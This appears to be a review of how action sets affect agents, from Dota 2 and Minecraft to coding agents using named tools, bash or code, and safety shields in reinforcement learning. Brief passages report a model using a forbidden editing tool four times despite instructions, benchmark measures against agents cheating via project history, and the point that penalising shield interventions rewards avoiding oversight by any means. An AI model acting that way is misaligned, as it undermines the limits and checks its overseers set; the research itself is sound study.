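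Planning with large actions need not permanently reduce performance. In *Multiscale Markov Decision Problems*, Bouvrie and Maggioni (2012) divide a problem into clusters of states connected by a few bottlenecks, such as doorways. They first solve a coarse version whose only states are the bottlenecks and whose actions each cross a whole cluster. They use this solution to guide the detailed calculation inside each cluster, then alternate between updating the coarse and detailed solutions until both converge. They prove that one such algorithm reaches the best policy for the original problem from any starting point.

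Dividing the states into small clusters saves computation. The estimated work at one level grows with the number of clusters times the cube of the cluster size. A single block of 1,000 states takes a billion units of work, while 100 clusters of ten states each take 100,000. The agent keeps all its primitive actions, and the large actions only organise the calculation. The method needs a model of the environment, and it saves most when the states fall into loosely connected clusters.

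### Handing over actions one at a time

OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system's neural network at first controlled a small set of actions, while hand-written scripts handled the rest. The designers gradually moved more actions from the scripts to the network. Each transfer raised the highest level of skill the system could reach, but it took engineering work and risked disrupting what the network had already learned.

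One risk of adding a new action was that the network would quickly learn never to use it, and so miss the rare situations in which it helped. Another risk came from "Buyback", which lets a player pay to bring a dead character back into the game. When the researchers switched this decision from a script to the network all at once, the network made worse choices than the script had. Because the system trained by playing against itself, both teams were now misusing Buyback, and the network began adapting its whole strategy to such games. Its overall skill would have dropped significantly, and would probably have recovered only after repeating a large amount of expensive training.

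The researchers instead introduced new actions gradually where they could, increasing the share of training games that included them from none to all. If the system's skill rating fell, they went back and tried again more slowly. Kanervisto and colleagues' advice to start with the necessary actions and restore others later follows the same logic, but the Buyback episode shows that restoring an action can itself cause problems.

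Four kinds of decision were still scripted at the end: which abilities to improve, which items to buy, which items to keep ready for use, and how to control the courier that delivers them. The researchers believed that the system could have played better without these scripts, but saw no reason to remove them because its play was already superhuman. If they were right, the scripts limited the best possible performance, but not to below the standard they were aiming for. Even with these decisions scripted, the network chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions at a typical step. The games used only 17 of the 117 characters and left out some items, so the result does not cover the full game.

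### Keeping a power grid running

*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison, because it tests the same agents with different numbers of actions. The agent runs a simulated electricity grid with 14 substations. It prevents overloads by changing how power lines, generators and consumers connect inside the substations. If it fails, the grid collapses and the episode ends.

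The researchers tested two kinds of agent. The "greedy" agent does not learn. Whenever a line nears its limit, it simulates every allowed action one step ahead and picks the best. The other was trained by reinforcement learning, and its results are averages over five training runs. The table shows the share of time steps each survived, first on a normal grid and then on one where an opponent attacks the lines. For the grid under attack, the learned agent had also trained under attack.

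| Allowed actions | Greedy agent | Greedy agent's time per decision | Learned agent | Greedy agent, under attack | Learned agent, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 (all) | 100% | 488 ms | 85.7% | 9.6% | 6.2% |
| 133 | 100% | 370 ms | 87.3% | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| 73 | 99.7% | 210 ms | 77.9% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 52.1% | 32 ms | 56.2% | 9.9% | 6.9% |

On the normal grid, removing a quarter of the actions did not lower the best possible performance, since the greedy agent still survived every step. The learned agent did slightly better with the shorter list, but a difference of less than two percentage points over five runs is weak evidence of an improvement. With only nine actions, 5% of the total, both agents survived a little over half the time, compared with 21% for an agent that did nothing.

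With the same nine actions, the greedy agent survived 52% and the learned agent survived 56%. The greedy agent looks only one step ahead, so it can miss an action that helps later. The best possible result with nine actions is at least 56% and may be higher, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much of the loss was unavoidable. The learned agents' scores also depended on their training settings, and the agent with 73 actions did better with different settings.

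Under attack, both kinds of agent did best with the smallest set of actions, which experts had chosen to emphasise robustness. If the attacks do not depend on which actions are available to the agent, the best possible performance with the full set is at least as high as with the smallest, so the agents must have chosen worse actions from the full set. But every agent failed early in every episode under attack, so these results only weakly support using small sets.

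On larger grids, with 36 or 118 substations, researchers often keep only 1% to 2% of the actions. They may have to, because checking many actions could take longer than the agent has to decide. But the results on the small grid suggest that it matters a great deal which actions they keep.

### Which actions suit Minecraft

In *OpenHA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared different kinds of action on more than 800 Minecraft tasks. They trained the agents from the same 7-billion-parameter model, which takes in images and text. One agent wrote keyboard and mouse commands directly. The others chose larger actions, which a separate, smaller program turned into key presses and mouse movements.

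| What the agent chooses | Moving about and gathering | Using menus, such as crafting | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard and mouse commands | 27.0% | 25.8% | 10.0% |
| Motions, such as "go forward" | 27.4% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| A verb and a position on the screen | 37.1% | 6.7% | 26.5% |
| Named skills, such as "chop down trees" | 11.3% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| Codes learned from recorded play | 24.4% | 3.0% | 8.5% |

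No kind of action was best on every task. The figures are average success rates, and the rates for individual tasks varied widely. The agent with named skills did poorly overall but succeeded 95% of the time at chopping down trees. The agent with motions succeeded almost every time at killing a sheep.

The score of zero for motions is the clearest example of an action set limiting performance. Using a menu requires clicking a particular item, and an agent that can only choose "turn left" or "go forward" cannot select one, however much it trains. An agent that chooses a verb and a screen position can point at things, which also helps it gather materials and fight, but it may have to wander to find a target that is out of sight.

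The smaller program that carries out the larger model's actions can also limit performance, however well the larger model chooses them. To remove this limit, Wang and colleagues trained a single model to write down a larger action as a plan and then produce the key presses itself. When the larger actions were motions, success in combat rose from 4.3% to either 15.8% or 25.6% (the paper's tables disagree). The single model also trained on more data, so the new design may not account for the whole gain. It was also much slower, running at about one frame a second instead of nearly four.

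*Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CrossHA, an agent trained to choose the kind of action at every step. It learned by reinforcement on 30 tasks, with a small penalty for each token it wrote, which encouraged it to use a short, high-level action when that was enough. The paper compares CrossHA with agents that had similar training but could use only one kind of action.

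| Agent | Success on the training tasks | Success on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level keyboard and mouse actions | 70.1% | 42.4% |
| Verb and screen position | 52.6% | 39.4% |
| Motions | 61.9% | 39.1% |
| CrossHA, choosing at each step | 68.8% | 49.1% |

The agent with low-level actions did slightly better on the tasks it had practised. In crafting, its success rate fell from 96% on practised tasks to 70% on unfamiliar ones, while CrossHA's fell only from 84% to 79%. Since low-level actions can reproduce any of the larger ones, CrossHA's advantage on unfamiliar tasks comes from having learned something that carries over better, not from a higher limit on performance. The agent with motions was marginally better than CrossHA at mining unfamiliar blocks, though.

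Having more kinds of action was not enough without training in which kind to choose. When He and colleagues left out that stage of training, CrossHA's success rate on unfamiliar tasks fell to 39.7%, below that of the agent with only low-level actions. All these results come from one game, and He and colleagues leave physical robots, where delays and safety add difficulties, to future work.

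## Specialised tools or an open shell for language-model agents

In the Minecraft studies, researchers trained each agent on the kind of action they later tested it with. Companies that build language-model agents more often choose tools for a model that is already trained, so a short list of actions saves little exploration. Whether the model already knows how to use those tools matters more.

### How a model acts by writing

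A language model produces text, and a program around it, the harness, turns some of that text into actions. At each turn the harness gives the model the task, a record of what has happened so far and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a tool call, which is a tool's name and its arguments. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the record. If the model names a tool that isn't available, the harness has nothing to run.

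Each typed tool does one job and accepts only certain arguments. In the harness built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), `edit_file` takes a file's location, the passage to replace and the new passage. The edit fails if the old passage isn't in the file, or if the model hasn't read the file first. A bash shell is a single tool that accepts any command the operating system can run. A code-execution tool accepts a whole program, usually in Python, and some versions keep the program's variables in memory for the next call.

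Suppose an agent has to change a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds in five files. With typed tools, it searches once, reads five files and makes five edits, which is eleven calls. With bash, one line can find and rewrite all five files. With a code tool, a short script can do the same, check each file before changing it and print only the exceptions. The shorter methods need more skill, because a badly written pattern will damage all five files.

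*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) traces the short history of agents that act by writing code. Researchers first had models write Python to do arithmetic. CodeAct, a 2024 system, extended this to actions in general, with the model writing Python instead of filling in a fixed form for each call. Companies including Anthropic and Cloudflare later reported that code could cut token use by 98% to 99%. Those reports concerned agents connected to outside services such as Salesforce and Stripe, and none included a coding benchmark.

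### From SWE-agent back to a plain shell

Software repair became a popular task for testing agents because a project's own tests can check the result. SWE-bench contains 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects. The agent receives a report and the project's code, and it succeeds if the relevant tests pass after its changes.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued in *SWE-agent* that language models need software designed for them, much as programmers benefit from a good editor. Their interface had a search command that returned at most 50 results, a viewer that showed up to 100 lines of a file, and an editing command that discarded changes containing certain errors. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of a 300-task subset, while the same model with an ordinary Linux shell solved 7.3%. Later papers quote this gain of 10.7 percentage points.

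That comparison slightly overstates the interface's benefit, because SWE-agent had a worked demonstration in its prompt and the shell agent did not. The shell agent solved 11.0% when given a demonstration, and SWE-agent solved 16.3% without one. When both agents had a demonstration or neither did, the interface raised the share solved by seven to nine percentage points.

Some specialised tools made the agent perform worse. When the search command showed its results one at a time, as many editors designed for people do, the agent tended to page through every match until it ran out of money or memory. It solved 12.0% of the tasks with this command, compared with 15.7% with no special search command.

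SWE-agent added new commands without restricting the model, since ordinary shell commands remained available. Its successor, mini-SWE-agent, removed the added commands and gives the model only bash, using about 100 lines of Python. According to the *mini swe agent* project page, it scores more than 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people have checked for clarity and fairness. SWE-bench now uses this bash-only setup for its default Verified ranking, so that differences in score reflect the models instead of their tools.

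The 18% and 74% scores came from different models and different sets of tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure the value of the interface. The scores show that a strong model can do well without designed tools, but not whether it would do better with them.

### Taking the named tools away

Fan and colleagues tested four models with and without named tools. Three were Nvidia's Nemotron-3 models, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and the fourth was Mistral-Medium-3.5, a 128-billion-parameter model from another company. Each model attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

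Agents had bash in both conditions. In one, they also had seven named tools for reading, writing, editing, listing and searching files and for fetching web pages. The rest of the harness was the same, including its planning tool, permission rules, 128,000-token memory limit and way of condensing old output.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified: named tools → bash only | Cost per task | Terminal-Bench: named tools → bash only | Cost per task |
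|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% → 10.2%* | $0.09 → $0.03 | 13.5% → 3.4%* | $0.14 → $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% → 42.4% | $0.34 → $0.35 | 28.1% → 23.6% | $0.28 → $0.41 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% → 69.4%* | $2.33 → $1.11 | 44.9% → 50.6% | $2.43 → $1.70 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% → 45.4%* | $3.14 → $1.72 | 37.1% → 43.8% | $2.22 → $2.75 |

The asterisks mark statistically significant differences in success. Fan and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks that a model solved in one condition and failed in the other, and adjusted for the number of comparisons. The 120B model's change is the only one on SWE-bench that could easily be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench, only the smallest model's loss is significant. Mistral solved six more tasks there and the 550B model five more, and each model attempted each task once per condition.

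The smallest model kept making tool calls it had learned in training, even though those tools were no longer available, instead of translating them into shell commands. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after such calls, and its average run fell from 71 turns to 15. Its bash-only runs were cheap largely because so many stopped early.

The largest model saved money by doing more with each command. With bash alone, it made 32% fewer tool calls on SWE-bench. It returned to files it had already edited an average of 1.5 times per task, down from 4.6, and its largest edit in a typical task grew from 18 lines to 54.

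When Mistral had only bash, its trouble on SWE-bench began before it had repaired anything. A third of these runs ended without an edit, compared with 1.2% when it had the named tools. Among the tasks it failed, the share in which it never found the right file rose from 16% with the named tools to 41% with only bash. Yet Mistral can use a shell, since it used bash for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench when every tool was available. On SWE-bench, with the same choice, it used bash for only 40% of its actions and relied more on the named tools to read, search and edit.

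Fan and colleagues caution that they compared whole interfaces, not just longer and shorter lists of tools. The model's instructions also differed between the two conditions. The named tools came with safeguards, such as an automatic check for errors after each edit to a Python file, which edits made through bash did not get. Mistral's 23-point loss on SWE-bench therefore reflects the removal of the tools, their instructions and their safeguards together.

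### The same answers at a different price

Yang, Yu and Desell removed even the ordinary shell tool, leaving one tool that runs Python and Bash code. They tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.5. Each agent worked in three setups: with its usual tools, with bash and some read-only file tools, and with the code tool alone.

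The agents attempted 100 repair tasks from SWE-bench and 93 new computation tasks, such as processing data or training a small model. The researchers ran every combination three times. To prevent cheating, they deleted each project's history, which might have contained the real fix, and added the grading tests only after the agent had finished.

The table compares the code tool with the cheaper of the two alternatives, which was bash for computation and the usual tools for repairs.

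| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6%* |
| Computation | Codex CLI | +2.5 points | −6.7% |
| Repairs | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% |
| Repairs | Codex CLI | +0.3 points | −19.9%* |

None of the differences in pass rate is significant, and only the two marked differences in cost are. The tools made no difference to the outcome of most tasks, as 74% to 95% of tasks, depending on the agent and the type of task, had the same result in all nine attempts. A small loss could still have gone undetected, since Fan and colleagues needed 500 tasks to confirm a difference of 3.6 points.

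Codex saved money on repairs by combining several look-ups in one script. It made 17 tool calls per task instead of 23, though it called the model about 18 times with either set of tools. It could also trim what each script printed, which cut the 99th-percentile output from about 40,000 characters to 17,000 and left the model less to read on later turns. Shortening the tool list alone did not produce this saving, since Codex cost 4.8% more on repairs with bash and the read-only tools than with its usual tools.

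The result for Claude Code on repairs was the opposite. Without its editing tool, it had to write a script for every change, and it produced 40% more output. The increase tended to be larger on tasks that required changing more text. But much of the extra cost came from long attempts at tasks it failed. On the 49 tasks that it usually solved with all three sets of tools, the code tool cost only 4.1% more, a difference that could easily be chance.

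The Codex results are weakened by the fact that the model could still use the file-editing tool it was supposed to avoid. Claude Code can switch tools off, but Codex CLI had no such setting for this tool, so the researchers told the model in the prompt not to use it. The model nearly always complied. In an audit of one round of repair tasks, the researchers counted four uses of the editing tool when the model was supposed to use only the code tool, compared with 344 when it had its usual tools.

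### Giving a clicking agent a keyboard shortcut to everything

Computer-use agents work from screenshots by clicking and typing, but some researchers have also given them programmatic actions. *UltraCUA* (2025) supplied hundreds of ready-made tools, including one that replaced dozens of clicks in a spreadsheet. *CoAct-1* (2025) used a coordinating model to assign each part of a task to either a programming agent or an agent that operated the mouse and keyboard. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes a single agent that chooses between clicks and shell commands at every step.

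Two studies from autumn 2026 measured what the extra actions add. Both used OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, with a limit of 50 steps per task. *HybridCUA* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a model with 9 billion parameters, and *OS-Helix* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used one with 27 billion.

| Agent | Clicking and typing only | With shell or code as well |
|---|---|---|
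| 9B model before extra training | 38.8% | 18.4% |
| 9B models after matched training | 50.4% | 53.6% |
| 27B model before extra training | 46.6% | 46.5% |
| 27B model after training with both | 52.1% | 62.8% |

Before training, the extra actions were useless or harmful. Chen and colleagues gave a shell to four other agents, and all four scored 2.5 to 11.5 points lower. Some rarely used it. One used the shell for 0.15% of its steps and kept clicking through long sequences that a single command could have replaced.

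Chen and colleagues then trained two versions of the 9B model, one that could only click and type and one that could also use the shell, with similar amounts of example data and the same practice tasks. The version with the shell did slightly better and took 14.0 steps per task instead of 22.1. Its training rewarded it for using the shell on tasks where the shell had a clear advantage and for avoiding it on others. Afterwards, it used the shell for 84% of its steps in operating-system tasks, but mostly clicked and typed in a web browser.

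Yang, Jin and colleagues trained one model to use both kinds of action and then switched its code tool off, which lowered its score by 10.6 points. Chen and colleagues' separately trained agents differed by only 3.2 points, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and training data differ. Taking code away from an agent that has learned to rely on it would presumably reduce performance more than training an agent without code from the start. Developers who restrict a finished model are taking away actions it has already learned to use.

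Training an agent to choose between clicks and code can also go wrong. A code action contains far more tokens than a click, so code dominated the learning signal in the standard training method that Yang, Jin and colleagues tried. The share of code actions rose from 28% to 40%, and the success rate fell from 62.8% to 60.5%. When they gave every step equal weight, the share of code actions was 26% and the success rate rose to 66.4%.

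The format of an agent's actions can affect how many tasks it solves. Chen and colleagues trained two agents on the same examples, written in two formats. Both agents could click, type and run commands. One had separate tools for the mouse and keyboard and for the shell, and it solved 38.8% of tasks. The other did everything through bash, writing its clicks as short Python programs, and it solved 46.0%.

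### Whether stronger models still need designed tools

If a designed interface mainly compensates for a weak model, its value should shrink as models improve. The Nemotron results fit this prediction well. On SWE-bench, removing the named tools lowered the smallest model's score by 15 points and the middle model's by 1.6, but raised the largest model's by 3.6. The success of mini-SWE-agent and the similar pass rates of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 also fit the prediction.

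Mistral had the highest SWE-bench score of the four models with the named tools, yet it lost the most when they were removed. General ability, at least as measured by SWE-bench, therefore can't be what decides whether a model needs the tools. Fan and colleagues suggest that skill with the shell matters, along with the type of task and the tools a model was trained on.

That explanation is plausible, but it becomes circular and predicts nothing if a model counts as good with the shell only because it does well when the shell is all it has. Mistral's choices offer some independent support, since its score fell on the benchmark where it had used bash less. But this is one model on two benchmarks, and its gain on Terminal-Bench may be chance. A developer would learn more from trying both interfaces with the intended model and tasks than from the model's overall score.

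Desktop work gives another reason for doubt, because the interface still makes a difference there even with much stronger models. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let models act through code, the mouse and keyboard, and the accessibility data that applications provide for screen readers. With accessibility data, an agent can refer to a button directly instead of finding it in a picture of the screen. The interface can carry out several such actions in one call and then report what changed on the screen.

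The new interface was compared with CUA Driver, an existing interface that also supports all three ways of acting. On OSWorld 2.0, a harder benchmark with longer tasks, GPT-6 Astra earned 72.4% of the available credit with the new interface, 3.55 points more than with CUA Driver. On the original OSWorld, four other models gained 6.5 points on average and cost 30% less to run. The models needed no further training, but written instructions helped. In tests with GPT-5.4, the instructions cut the share of desktop tool calls that the software rejected for faulty arguments from 17.4% to 1.4%.

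So the claim holds better for programming than for desktop work. A capable model may gain little from a special command for reading files when it already knows several shell commands that do the same. Screenshots and mouse coordinates are clumsier to work with, so a better interface can still save the model many steps. But even in desktop work, a stronger model can matter more than a better interface. The two highest OSWorld results that Yang, Jin and colleagues collected, both around 73%, came from large general models that only clicked and typed.

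### Shorter lists with the same reach

These experiments greatly changed the agents' lists of actions but barely changed what the agents could achieve. In Fan and colleagues' study, agents had Bash in both conditions, and Bash can read, write and search files and fetch web pages. In Yang, Yu and Desell's study, the code tool could run any Bash command, and the researchers turned off permission prompts and sandboxes throughout.

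Adding code actions to a computer-use agent also lets it do very little that it couldn't do before. *OS-Wizard* (2026), another system that combines clicks with code, uses code actions for commands an agent could also enter through the graphical interface. An agent that only clicks and types can usually open a terminal and type a shell command. Chen and colleagues made some of their training examples by finding places where an agent had done this and replacing the keystrokes with a direct shell action. A limit of 50 steps can rule out a long sequence of clicks in practice, but it doesn't change what the agent could do with more steps.

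If an agent can still reach the same outcomes, its best possible performance is unchanged, apart from the effect of such limits on steps. Mistral therefore lost 23 points because it used its available actions poorly, and a different model or better training might recover them. The experiments measure how much an interface helps a particular model, but not how much capability a safety limit would remove.

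Neither the 24.6% saving nor Mistral's loss shows how safety restrictions affect an agent's efficiency or capability, because the permission rules in Fan and colleagues' harness applied in both conditions. Those rules blocked commands such as `sudo`, which runs a command with an administrator's powers, and `git push`. To measure their effect, researchers would have to keep the tools the same, switch the rules on and off, and count the tasks that the agent could no longer finish. A shorter list of tools does not necessarily make an agent safer either. In this harness, removing the named tools also removed the checks that came with them.

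## What it costs to block unsafe actions

Reinforcement learning offers many experiments that compare agents with and without a safety rule, and there are now some for language-model agents too.

A safety rule can lower the performance ceiling in two ways. As before, A is the full repertoire and B the part that the rule allows. If S is the set of actions that really are safe, the whole loss is

V*_A − V*_B = (V*_A − V*_S) + (V*_S − V*_B)

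A delivery robot that crosses the road against the lights may save a minute. Giving up that minute is part of V*_A − V*_S, the loss from acting safely, which a better rule can't reduce. If the designer forbids the robot to cross roads at all, it also can't reach any customers on the far side. That further loss is V*_S − V*_B, and it arises because the rule is imprecise.

### Masking, replacement and projection

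*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts blocking methods by what happens to an unsafe action. They all use a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if software can verify that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. If the software's model of the environment is sound, these methods block every unsafe action, but they may also block safe actions that the software can't verify.

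Masking removes the unverified actions before the agent chooses. If π(a|s) is the probability that the agent would have chosen action a, the masked policy is

π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a) π(a|s) / Σ φ(s, b) π(b|s)

where the sum runs over every action b. Say a robot facing a ledge would go forward with probability 0.4, left with 0.3, right with 0.2 and back with 0.1. Going forward is unsafe, so its probability becomes zero. Dividing the others by their total, 0.6, gives 0.5 for left, 0.33 for right and 0.17 for back. In a neural network, the software does this by overwriting the score of the forbidden action with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before it converts the scores into probabilities.

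With replacement, the agent chooses first, and the software swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one. If the designer has picked "back" as the failsafe action, the robot goes back with probability 0.5, while left and right keep their old probabilities. The software can instead pick a safe action at random, which raises the probability of all three safe actions equally.

Projection swaps an unsafe choice for the nearest safe one. This requires a measure of distance, so it suits continuous actions such as thrust or steering angle. Imagine a motor that accepts any thrust from −10 to 10, of which only −5 to 5 is safe at the moment:

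| Method | Agent chooses 8 | Agent chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement with a failsafe value of 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Replacement at random | anything from −5 to 5 | 2 |
| Projection | 5 | 2 |
| Masking, by shrinking the whole range | 4 | 1 |

Masking a continuous range of actions the way Krasowski and colleagues proposed alters even choices that were already safe. Projection changes only unsafe choices, moving each to the edge of the safe range. In their experiments, projection often left the agent with very few safe actions at the next step, and small rounding errors sometimes prevented the software from finding a solution. Replacement needs the least computation because it requires only one safe action, whereas masking a list of actions requires checking every entry.

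### Computing a shield

The safety function has to come from somewhere. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe software that computes a shield from a model of the environment, a safety rule such as "never enter lava", and a threshold δ for acceptable risk. The model lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every outcome. Before training begins, the software calculates the risk of each action in each state:

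risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p_min(s′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and p_min(s′) is the probability of eventually breaking the rule from s′ if the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows any action whose risk is at most δ. If every action in a state is too risky, it allows only the least risky one.

For example, suppose a robot on a slippery floor can either walk along the edge of a lava pool or move away from it. If it walks along the edge, it has a 10% chance of sliding in and is otherwise safe, so the risk is 0.1. If it moves away, it has a 10% chance of slipping to a tile from which even the best route has a 5% risk, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. With a threshold of 0.01, the shield allows only moving away. With a threshold of 0.001, both actions are too risky, so the shield allows the less risky one, which is again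 moving away.

The threshold applies to one action at a time. An agent that took an independent 1% risk at each of 100 steps would break the rule at least once in 63% of episodes, even though the shield allowed every step. To limit risk over a whole episode, designers therefore need to set the threshold much lower than the total risk they will accept.

Building the model is the hard part, though it doesn't always have to be complete. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) proves that to build a shield that rules out violations altogether, designers need to know only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. When they lack even that, they can estimate a model from experience. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield computed from a model learned from sampled steps, and *Adaptive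 Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps revising the shield as data arrive. But the agent can discover that a shield is too strict only by trying something it forbids, so making the shield more precise means giving up some safety during learning.

### The 2022 benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues were the first to compare masking, replacement and projection directly. In the harder of their two tasks, a simulated drone had to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They trained each combination of shield and learning algorithm ten times. Replacement swapped unsafe actions for random safe ones. The table gives average rewards after training, with values closer to zero being better. TD3 and PPO are standard learning algorithms.

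| Algorithm | No shield | Violation rate without a shield | Masking | Replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.90 | 95% | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | 94% | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| PPO, fixed list of actions | −0.11 | 0% | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.34 |

No shielded agent ever broke the safety rule. In the top two rows, the shields also greatly increased the reward, because the unshielded drones spent nearly all their time in unsafe states and hovered poorly. In the bottom row, PPO with a fixed list of actions learned to hover safely by itself, so shielding brought no benefit. Replacement barely increased the shortfall in reward there, but masking and projection more than doubled it.

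Replacement performed best during training, averaged over the five algorithms in the study. In the easier task, balancing a pendulum, most agents did about equally well with or without a shield. Both tasks are small simulations with well-understood physics, so the ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere. The result more likely to hold is that safety and reward often rose together, and that the shield reduced performance mainly where the agent didn't need it.

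### Which action the learner should get credit for

When a shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm has to record what happened. If the robot at the ledge chose "forward" and the shield made it step back, the algorithm can credit the result to "forward", to "back", or to both. It can also credit "forward" but subtract a penalty for the intervention. Krasowski and colleagues tried all four options on the drone, using random replacement. The table shows the reward, followed by the share of steps on which the shield still intervened after training.

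| What the learner records | PPO, fixed list of actions | TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| The action it chose | −0.13, 2% | −0.19, 12% |
| The action it chose, with a penalty | −0.11, 0% | −0.21, 13% |
| The action the shield executed | −0.42, 82% | −0.18, 7% |
| Both | −0.38, 32% | −0.21, 6% |

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises training the agent's value estimator on the executed action, since that action produced the result. This is sound for TD3, which can learn from any recorded experience. PPO's updates rely on the assumption that its current policy chose the actions it learns from, and random replacements violate that assumption. The PPO agent that learned from these replacements still chose an unsafe action on four out of five steps.

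Crediting the chosen action has a different drawback. The robot may learn that "forward" at a ledge is harmless, because the shield has always turned it into a step back. A penalty for triggering the shield corrects this, and gave the best average results in the benchmark. But it also rewards the agent for avoiding intervention by any means it has, which matters more with a capable agent than with a simulated drone.

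Masking avoids the question for a fixed list of actions, since the agent chooses the action it executes. But the agent learns nothing about the forbidden action. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* gives an example with four equally scored actions, one of them masked, in which the agent picks a permitted action and receives a reward of 1. The update raises the chosen action's score by 0.67, lowers the scores of the other two permitted actions by 0.33 each, and leaves the masked action's score unchanged. Without the mask, the update would have lowered that action's score by 0.25.

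### When a shield speeds up learning

A shield helps learning most when random behaviour usually ends in disaster. Carr and colleagues tested six grid tasks in which the agent could observe only part of its situation. In one, called Obstacle, the agent had to find the exit of a maze with hidden traps. An agent moving at random lasted about 12 steps before falling into a trap. A shield kept it out of the traps, and it reached the exit after about 47 random steps on average. The shielded learner therefore had many more successes to learn from.

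In another task, Evade, the agent had to reach a door while a faster robot chased it. The shield raised the success rate of random behaviour from about 1% to 8%, but it helped a trained agent only marginally. It often blocked no moves, and when it did block one, the agent usually had an equally good alternative. The unsafe moves also rarely led to a collision, so an unshielded agent lost little by making them.

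Pranger and Könighofer's 2026 experiments added slippery floors and hostile characters to MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In one test, the agent crossed slippery ground beside lava, with a 10% chance of sliding north or south depending on the tilt of the tile. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it kept falling in throughout training. In a second test, an adversary patrolled the grid and the shield allowed no risk. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, but the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary and its reward stayed low.

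These tests favour the shield because the software generates the safety model directly from the game, so the model matches the game exactly. The method also has to list every state, which limits it to small environments.

### When caution lowers reward

If the software can verify very few actions as safe, a shielded agent may do almost nothing. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that stays at the side of the road forever. A risk threshold of zero can have the same effect when every route to the goal carries some risk.

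But an agent without a shield can become even more cautious. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) built a grid in which an agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava. About 94% of episodes contained no lava, but after enough 1,000-point losses, staying put looked like the best policy. A learning algorithm designed to limit worst-case losses hardly moved, whether it was set to be more or less averse to risk. Ordinary PPO, which is not designed for safety, also stopped moving in most runs.

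The researchers' own agent kept a table of fatal mistakes. Each time it stepped into lava, it recorded the action and the situation, and a mask stopped it from repeating that action there. It was the only agent to settle on the best policy. When ten agents shared one table, they reached that policy about ten times faster than agents with separate tables. The mask was precise because it blocked only actions that had already proved fatal.

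This precision requires some agent to make each mistake once. The agents also got immediate feedback from the environment on which action had been the mistake. In a real accident, the fatal decision may come many steps before the crash, at the last point where someone could still have avoided it. The table works only in worlds where exactly the same situation can recur.

### Removing a shield after training

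Designers may want to remove a shield once training is over, for instance because it was stricter than the task requires. Carr and colleagues counted the episodes with a safety violation, averaged over their six tasks:

| Training | During training (5,000 episodes) | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
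| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

An agent that suddenly loses its shield has never experienced the consequences of an unsafe action, so it has to discover them by making mistakes. The researchers removed the shield gradually by applying it with a probability that fell from one to zero. The agent then experienced occasional bad outcomes while the shield still protected it most of the time, and its reward stayed close to that of an agent with a permanent shield.

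*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking* reports a similar dependence on a mask in a small strategy game, where agents learned to harvest resources. The mask kept agents from trying to select invalid units. With it, they earned the full 40 points on maps of every size. When the mask was removed after training, the score fell to 33.5 on the smallest map (16 cells) and to 17.4 on the largest (576 cells). On the second-largest map, agents tried to select an invalid unit about 165 times in a game of at most 200 steps. Even without the mask, these agents did better than most agents trained with penalties instead, which scored 1 point or less on all but the smallest map.

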